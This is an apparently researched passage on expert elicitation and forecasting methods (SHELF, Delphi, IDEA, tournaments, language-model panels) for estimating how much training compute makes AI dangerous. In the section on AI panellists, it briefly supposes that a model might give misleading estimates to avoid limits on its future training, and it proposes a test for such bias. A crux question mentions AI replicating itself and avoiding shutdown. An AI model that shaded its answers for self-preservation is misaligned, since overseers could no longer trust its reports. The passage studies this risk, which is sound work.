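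The organisers then convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 10^25, an upper limit of 10^29 and a best guess of 10^27, with 60% confidence in the range. A common rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by the desired confidence divided by the stated confidence. For a 90% interval, the factor is 90/60, or 1.5. Each distance grows from two orders of magnitude to three, so the new interval runs from 10^24 to 10^30.

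This rule is simple but probably makes intervals too narrow. If the expert's uncertainty followed a normal curve, a 60% interval would have to be widened by a factor of 1.95 to become a 90% interval, which would run from about 10^23.1 to 10^30.9. Studies that use the rule may therefore overstate experts' overconfidence.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question on 79 specialists in public health and ecology. The specialists' 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. Two of the three studies compared the four-step question with a version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step version appeared to reduce overconfidence, though the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

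### How overconfident experts are

The Australian study shows how overconfident working specialists can be. The country's defence department wanted to know how many aircraft of a type it had never flown would be lost in service. Hemming and colleagues added 14 questions whose answers they could check, all in the four-step format. Twenty people finished, but the researchers excluded eleven who had seen or already knew some of the answers. On average, the remaining nine experts' 90% intervals contained the true answer to only five of the 14 questions (36%). Neither experience nor self-rated expertise appeared to predict who did well.

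Averaging the nine distributions with equal weights helped far more than anything else. Before the experts had discussed anything, the combined 90% intervals contained the true answer for 13 of the 14 questions (93%). The combined intervals were about twice as wide as a typical expert's, but this loss of precision was worth accepting because the experts' narrow intervals had been misleading.

Discussion then improved the individual answers. Eight of the nine experts became better calibrated, with a median gain of 18 percentage points, although six still failed the study's test of statistical accuracy. The combined intervals stayed at 93%. This is only indirect evidence for SHELF, because the experts revised their answers privately after the discussion and the researchers averaged them by formula. It does support asking several people and letting them compare reasons, as does a larger exercise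 on the Great Barrier Reef with 76 participants. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that group averages almost always beat individuals and that a second round improved both.

The evidence for asking about limits first is weaker. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, gave 550 members of an online panel the four-step question, with the best guess either first or last. The order did not significantly affect calibration, and either way the 80% intervals contained the truth only about 62–67% of the time. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last. The participants were not experts, and every answer was a percentage between 0 and 100, so the order could still matter for a quantity that might span ten orders of magnitude. Some evidence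 also supports asking for the two limits separately. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe an earlier experiment in which this slightly reduced overconfidence compared with asking for a range, perhaps because people search their memory twice.

Quartiles may need correcting as well. In a study by Alpert and Raiffa, true values fell outside people's quartiles twice as often as inside, when they should have done so equally often. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, suggests widening a quick first range by half, on a logarithmic scale for positive quantities. This would change Leila's original quartiles to 10^25.5 and 10^28.5 and raise the chance of danger below 10^24 from 2% to 9%.

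But such a correction could overshoot. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. Leila has also already widened her range after two challenges, and the rule is meant for unchallenged answers. Organisers would do better to report the corrected range as a sensitivity check than to change an expert's answers without asking.

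### Does it all depend on the facilitator?

The most serious worry about SHELF is that a confident speaker could dominate the discussion if a weak facilitator lets it happen. Senior people can silence junior ones, and two like-minded experts can take over a group. Hemming and colleagues thought meeting in person led to better discussion than working remotely but made strong personalities harder to manage. Anonymous rounds reduce this risk but make the exchange less open.

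O'Hagan accepts that the facilitator's skill matters as much as the experts' knowledge. He advises facilitators to draw out quieter members, cut short those who talk too much, and remember that two people making the same argument do not make it twice as strong. The private round also protects independent views, because everyone commits to an answer before hearing anyone else's. According to SHELF's website, even an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following the documents carefully. That may be true for a routine medical question, but a panel on how much compute makes AI dangerous might include both campaigners for a compute cap and employees of the companies it would restrict, and would need an experienced facilitator.

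O'Hagan also reports that, in his experience, experts have always agreed on the impartial observer's distribution. Agreement is weak evidence that the protocol works, because a group under one person's influence would agree too. There is little evidence about accuracy, which would be more informative. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared SHELF with equal weighting and with Cooke's classical model in an elicitation for one clinical trial. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. O'Hagan says that nobody can yet tell which protocol is most accurate, because a proper test would need many real experts, randomly assigned to methods, and questions with known answers.

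Organisers of a compute panel can still make undue influence visible. They should publish the private distributions, without names, and their equally weighted average alongside the group's final distribution. If the group puts the chance that AI becomes dangerous below 10^25 FLOP at 3%, but the private answers average 12%, negotiators should expect to find in the written record what changed the experts' minds.

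## Delphi rounds and their variants, with human and AI panels

A SHELF workshop needs a facilitator who can stop a confident speaker from swaying the group. The Delphi method tries to avoid this problem by keeping the experts apart and their answers anonymous. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s, and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an experimental application in 1963.

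### How the rounds work

In a Delphi study of how much training compute makes AI dangerous, the organisers would first send every expert the written question and a dossier of evidence. Each expert would privately give quantiles, with written reasons. The facilitator would remove the names and circulate a summary of the spread of answers, the main arguments for higher and lower figures, and the reasoning behind any outliers. Experts would then revise or defend their first answers, and the facilitator would circulate a new summary.

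The organisers also need a rule for when to stop. Delphi studies traditionally aimed for consensus, which puts pressure on the last dissenters because their disagreement means another questionnaire for everyone. Stopping when answers no longer change much between rounds is better, because it lets a panel finish with a stable disagreement. Organisers can also fix the number of rounds in advance, as in the AI studies described below.

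*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three Delphi rounds typically take three to four months. AI companies would probably release new models in that time, so some experts would change their answers because of the releases and others because of the summary of the panel's previous answers. The questionnaire should ask experts which of the two changed their answers.

Anonymity also makes misunderstandings harder to clear up. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues) mentions an attempt to elicit probability distributions by Delphi that was considerably delayed, possibly because the experts could not talk to each other or to the facilitator. A panellist who overlooked the rule that teams may train a specialised model could spend three rounds answering the wrong question.

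### What agreement is worth

Hanea and colleagues warn that experts' answers may move closer together over the rounds without becoming more accurate. The experts might agree because they have shared evidence, or because none of them wants to be the outlier. The table shows how five invented experts might respond in each case. Each figure is one expert's median for danger-onset compute, in log10 FLOP.

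| Round | Five medians | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25, 26, 27, 28, 31 | 27.4 | 6 |
| Second, if everyone moves halfway to the average | 26.2, 26.7, 27.2, 27.7, 29.2 | 27.4 | 3 |
| Second, if the highest expert has new evidence | 27, 28, 28.5, 29, 30 | 28.5 | 3 |

Moving towards the average can be sensible for one expert, because other experts' answers are evidence. But if all five do it, the panel has gained no new information, and negotiators who see only the second round will think the uncertainty has halved. In the last row, the expert who answered 10^31 has described tests that the others had not seen, and the average rises by about one order of magnitude.

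A change in the average between rounds suggests that experts have learned something, though the average could also stay the same because strong arguments on both sides cancel out. Organisers could test this more reliably by showing a random half of the panel only the numbers and the other half only the reasons. If the estimates of those who saw only numbers converge just as much, the arguments probably had little to do with it. Organisers can also give two separate panels the same dossier. If evidence is behind the agreement, both panels should reach roughly similar estimates.

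### IDEA: discuss openly, answer privately

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant of Delphi that lets experts talk to each other. The experts study the question and each give a private first answer. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them, in person or online, with a facilitator. Afterwards each gives a second, anonymous answer, and the organisers combine the second answers by formula. The exercise on the Great Barrier Reef, described in the section on SHELF, used this protocol.

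The discussion is meant to share evidence and make sure everyone understands the question in the same way. The experts don't have to agree, whereas a SHELF group has to settle on one distribution. They lose some anonymity, but someone who gave in during an argument can still return to their original view in the second answer.

Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions about world events, usually in groups of about ten. Most of those who changed their answers after discussion moved closer to the true outcome. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so reconsidering the question might have been enough to produce the improvement.

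Participants who posted more comments and shared more sources made more accurate forecasts. Ranges generally narrowed after discussion, but these participants' ranges were not significantly narrower than others'. The researchers speculate that people became more confident just from seeing other people's ranges. If so, exchanging arguments improved accuracy, while seeing others' ranges mainly raised confidence, though the more active participants may have been better forecasters anyway.

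### SaferAI's two cyber studies

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot in which the nonprofit SaferAI used IDEA to study cybercrime. Experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They considered five tasks from a security benchmark, assuming for each that it was the hardest task the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 and 330 minutes to complete these tasks.

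Eleven of the twenty people invited agreed to take part. Two could not attend, two left after the first hour, and seven answered every item. The researchers then excluded two people who had misread the question. The published table has only five people's answers to the third and fourth tasks.

The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure professional forecasters had given for another study. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the benchmark's hardest tasks. The baseline probably influenced these estimates. For the easiest task, every final answer in the table is between 25.5% and 30%, and nobody knows what the experts would have said with a baseline of 10%. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their answer with each task because the tasks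 came in order of difficulty.

The experts worked in two groups, with 7.5 minutes to give a first answer, 5 to discuss it and 2.5 to revise it. Their answers to the fourth task show that agreement within a group can mean little.

| Group | First answers | Answers after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Members within each group came closer to agreeing, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A had decided that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B had decided that benchmark puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real malware. Each group heard mostly its own argument. With only three people in one group and two in the other, the gap might be due to who happened to be in each, but an organiser who ran a single group would not have seen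 it. A compute panel could run two groups, then have them exchange reasons before each member gives a final private answer.

On the first task, one member of group B began at 75% and dropped to 30% after the discussion, without writing down a reason. The expert may have misread the question and been corrected by the others, or may have given in to the group. The participants did find parts of the question unclear, and asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once.

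SaferAI's later work covers whole attacks. In the method from Murray and colleagues' paper on risk modelling, experts give a best guess and a range for each step, and these estimates are linked to benchmark scores. When a new model appears, analysts can use its scores to update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again. A compute panel could do something similar by stating in advance how particular test results would change its distribution.

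In a ransomware study from the same project, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Lorenz and Fritz report that the experts' median estimate for the number of criminal groups was 30 at the highest level, up from a supplied baseline of 10. The median for attempts per group rose from 200 to 400. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a sixfold increase in attempted attacks, not counting any change in how often they succeed.

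### A Delphi with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and more traditional Delphi in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three online rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. The panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies, according to the study's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

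The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but rated the severity of only those they knew about, so each kind was rated by between 34 and 163 people. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Before each new round, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other experts.

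If companies and governments carried on as usual, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as weapons development or deception, and it fell to 12% if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. With those efforts, the average was still at least 5% for every risk.

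These figures are averages, and Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. An average of about 21% could come from a panel in which everyone says about 21%, or from one in which a quarter say 70% and the rest say 5%. Negotiators would want to know which kind of panel it was, and readers can check in the published data. The definition of catastrophe is also broad, since it includes a large enough financial loss even if nobody dies.

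The panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Some people nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people the researchers could track from invitation to response completed the survey. The later questionnaires came with each expert's previous answers filled in. This saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged, so stable answers are weaker evidence that experts reconsidered their views and kept them.

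The study defined consensus strictly for ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. More than 60% of experts had to choose the median rating on a five-point scale, and at least 90% had to be within one point of it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this standard, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no such standard for severity, because the experts had given whole distributions. A compute panel should also collect distributions and not require consensus, because demanding agreement on one figure would hide the disagreement about low amounts of compute that a cap has to take into account.

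### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. They gave a model the question, the evidence and one of five personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each persona produced an estimate and a written reason. A mediator, also a language model, summarised the answers without names, and the personas then revised their answers. The longest batch of runs took 34 minutes, and all the reported runs together cost about $530.

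Nobody can directly check estimates of an unobservable quantity, such as the amount of training compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Lorenz and Fritz therefore set two tests that any reliable estimator should pass. It must be accurate on similar quantities whose values are known, and its answers must get better with relevant evidence and worse without it. They treat sensible reasoning and agreement with human experts as supporting evidence only, because experts can be wrong.

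In the first test, the researchers hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' scores. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91–0.98 across three benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. Memory does not seem to explain the result, because the errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked the models to recall scores on the oldest benchmark without any evidence.

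The second test removed the names of the agents and benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks, correlations that had been above 0.9 became negative. Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names, so the models were relying on prior information about each agent.

Both results are impressive, but they are weak evidence about Delphi itself, because the panellists answered in a single round. One of the high correlations also comes partly from mixing easy and hard kinds of task. Guessing the average for each kind gave a correlation of 0.79, and within one kind of task the panel's correlation was about 0.71. On another benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Estimating danger-onset compute requires the same kind of extrapolation if no existing model has the dangerous capability.

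The AI panellists' "plausibility ranges" were less reliable than their best guesses, containing the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The ranges had no stated confidence level, so the researchers do not count this as a failure of calibration. But a panel on a compute cap needs reliable low quantiles, which accurate best guesses do not guarantee.

The researchers also repeated three human studies with AI models. In SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. Agreement was much worse for open-ended quantities. At the highest capability level in the ransomware study, the median number of criminal groups was 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. In a study of sea-level rise, the two models' medians for the year 2300 under strong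 warming differed by a factor of 2.6. The amount of training compute at which AI becomes dangerous is also open-ended, so different models would probably disagree widely about it.

In one case the second round made the answers worse. The ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts estimated the payment among payers, but four of the five personas in each AI panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The one Opus persona that read the question as the humans did started at $575,000. After seeing the summary, it dropped to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." Its GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its answer and pointed out that the others seemed to be using a different definition. After the researchers reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

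Conformity among people is harder to spot. The human experts' answers in the ransomware study also moved closer together between rounds, but they mentioned the panel's average or the feedback in only 0.6% of their written reasons. Written reasons are therefore a poor test of why experts changed their answers, so it is more important to publish the first-round answers.

### AIRO and the accuracy of AI forecasters

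The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that shows language models' estimates of catastrophic risk and updates weekly. Each model searches the web and reads sources before giving its probabilities. The dashboard takes the unweighted median of the models' separate answers, so they do not form a Delphi panel.

At its launch in September 2026, AIRO used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' median probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity.

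| By the end of | AIRO | Human experts, on a similar question |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the other two must each have been about 4.5% or higher. Opus 5's estimate was therefore closer to the human experts' than to the other models', which the median does not show.

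AIRO also tests how the estimated risk changes if AI improves faster than expected. When each model assumed that the best AI in six months would score at the 75% quantile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A similar question could use training compute instead of capability.

Trust in these figures should depend partly on how well AI forecasts events that people can check. In July 2026 several AI systems matched superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run predictions, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected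 that parity would come later, in November.

The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also points out that an older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat the market price they were given, and a compute panel would have no market price to copy.

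In a more recent contest that used fresh human forecasts, ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI now matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve soon.

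A question about danger-onset compute is conditional, because it asks what would happen if a team trained a model with a certain amount of compute. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the systems weaker than top superforecasters. The question also concerns AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. An AI panel with the same bias would overestimate danger-onset compute and make a loose cap look safe.

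### Shared errors and self-assessment

Five personas of one language model are not equivalent to five experts, because their answers tend to be too similar. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first answers differed by only 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, but by 4.8 points when the same persona ran on different models. After the second round, the difference between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4.

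Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent panellists. If n panellists have equally large errors and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent panellists. With a correlation of 0.8, five panellists are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred to about 1.25. With a correlation of 0.3, five are equivalent to about 2.3. These correlations are only illustrations, and nobody can measure the real one for a question that has never resolved, but they show why adding personas hardly helps.

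Using several models is better, though they are trained on much of the same text. AIRO's first four models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Human experts also read the same papers and share some errors. The models' training data probably includes the human experts' published estimates too, so an AI panel that agrees with a human one is not independent confirmation. Weak panellists can also make a panel less accurate. In Metaculus's contest, a team of all 274 AI systems finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten.

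For now, AI panels are most useful for preparing a human panel. As in the ransom example, they can expose an ambiguous question within minutes. Organisers could also rerun them with different assumed dates for the algorithms to see which assumptions matter most. If organisers also want the models' estimates of danger-onset compute, they should report each model's estimates separately and not combine them with the human experts' estimates.

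AI panellists would also be judging how dangerous systems like themselves are. Their developers decide how they talk about their own abilities and, like company employees on a human panel, have a commercial interest in where a cap is set. A model might also give misleading answers to avoid limits on future training. AIRO's results do not show whether this happens, because a difference between two models' answers could come from bias or honest disagreement.

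Panellists would find it harder to act on self-interest if the evidence hid the names of the models, but the benchmark tests suggest that this would also remove much of the information that makes estimates accurate. A better test would be to describe an invented model's test results, attribute the model at random to the panellist's own developer or to a rival, and ask the panellist how dangerous it is. If the answers depend on which developer is named, the organisers have found a bias and can estimate its size.

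## Forecasting tournaments and the gap between experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute has also used tournaments to ask superforecasters and domain experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2022 the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion barely changed either figure. A panel asked how much training compute makes AI dangerous might split in the same way if the two groups disagree about that amount, but it might not if they disagree only about what would happen once AI is dangerous.

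### How a tournament works

Every question needs a rule for deciding the answer. A score on a named benchmark is easy to check, but for vaguer events the organisers may have to appoint a judge. One question in the institute's 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any work people can. A 2026 question depends on whether more than half of the institute's panel agree that AGI exists.

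The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

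Organisers often put forecasters in teams to share evidence, and offer prizes for accuracy or persuasive reasons. They then combine the forecasts. The institute prefers the median, because a few extreme answers cannot move it far. On the 2022 tournament's first resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

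### When a question resolves in 2100 or never

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) points out that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Survival would also provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and humanity survives. Their Brier scores differ trivially, at 0.0009 and about 0.00001. The first forecaster gave survival a 97% chance and the second gave it 99.62%, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of only 1.03. It would take something like a hundred independent risks of the same kind to tell which forecaster was better.

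Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, so forecasters' short-run records may not show how well they predict long-run risks. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers therefore paid participants partly for predicting one another's long-run answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

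Forecasts of danger-onset compute are even harder to score, because the quantity is the result of a hypothetical experiment. An effective cap would also prevent the training of models that might show the estimate was wrong. Organisers could still score some bounds. For example, if a model trained with 10^27 FLOP passes the test for dangerous capability, a forecast that gave a 95% chance of danger beginning above 10^27 would score badly. A failed test would be much less informative, because it sets no firm lower bound.

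### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its lead researcher, Ezra Karger, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he wanted to give policy debates a reference set of probabilities, even if the superforecasters and experts both turned out to be wrong.

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two numbers are probably swapped, because the same summary reports answers on AI risk from 88 superforecasters. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI; the others worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants gave probabilities, wrote their reasons and revised both in discussion with a team.

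"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The median probabilities that AI would cause each were as follows.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
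| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The groups also disagreed about the total risk from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the gap on AI may come from a general tendency to expect disaster.

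Few people changed their minds, despite prizes for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they would not soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

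The discussion may have been poor, though. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, recalled in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the tournament spread people's attention over 59 questions. He said many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In comments on the institute's announcement, another participant said feedback usually took more than a week, and a reader cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The tournament was therefore a weak test of whether better arguments could close the gap.

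### Two months of structured disagreement

The institute ran a more intensive test in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%.

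Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

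| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even after two months, the most worried sceptic gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. The change in the median is therefore poor evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

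The participants and organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. They came up with about 250 ideas, and participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 and about an hour on each of four. The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

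The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could settle most of a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. To see why, suppose a worried forecaster gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a doubtful one gives 1%, a gap of 24 points. Both think there is a 60% chance that METR will find the capability. If it does, they will move to 35% and 1.5%, a gap of 33.5 points. If it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 0.25%, a gap of 9.75 points. The average of the two gaps, weighted by their probabilities, is 24 points, the same as now.

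This happens because each forecaster's present probability is already an average of the ones they might hold later. The expected gap can shrink only if the two forecasters disagree about how likely METR is to find the capability, or if the one whose probability is now higher might end up with the lower one. Organisers of a compute panel should therefore look for tests whose results the experts predict differently. "Could a model trained with ten times as much compute finish a month-long project alone?" is a useful crux if some experts say 80% and others say 10%, but it will do little to narrow the gap if everyone says 50%.

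The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Short-term economic effects and many milestones in AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups. New test results might therefore reduce disagreement about how much compute a capability needs but still leave a large disagreement about the risk of extinction.

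### The two groups in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month through a panel known as LEAP, described in the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The eighth wave of surveys (April and May 2026) included questions about AI progress, and the ninth (May and June) included questions about major risks. The figures below are medians from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and its report on the ninth wave.

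| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance by the end of 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% |
| Year of that event, if it happens | 2035 | 2035 |
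| Chance by 2030 that the US, UK or EU restricts an AI release on safety grounds | 50% | 50% |

The superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts and are slightly more likely to expect a major harm event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the groups already gave similar forecasts on most questions in late 2025, but the experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much.

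Superforecasters also seem to have changed their views a great deal since 2022. In a survey after the XPT, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. The 2026 medians imply a chance of about 40% by 2047 (80% × 50%). Part of the difference must come from differing definitions, because the 2026 question covers only non-physical work.

Agreement about harm events does not imply agreement about catastrophe, which again means the death of more than 10% of humanity. Forecasters most often expected a harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and 50 deaths are far fewer than 800 million. For catastrophe, the ninth wave gave experts two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

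| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow one. Forecasters on both sides reasoned that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. The difference between 10% and 2% may not reflect the benefit of a compute cap, because a cap might not produce the slow scenario. Some experts may also have taken rapid progress as a sign that AI is more powerful than they had thought, which a cap would not change.

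The institute's report gives no matching catastrophe medians for superforecasters, so it cannot show whether the gap on catastrophe has narrowed. Experts' estimates have fallen since the XPT, whose AI experts gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. LEAP's experts, without any assumption about the speed of progress, gave 2% and 5%, the figures that the Forecasting Research Institute compared with its AI models' forecasts. LEAP's figure for 2100 is closer to the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022 than to the XPT experts' 12%. But LEAP recruited different experts, so the lower figures don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

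### Why the groups disagree about risk

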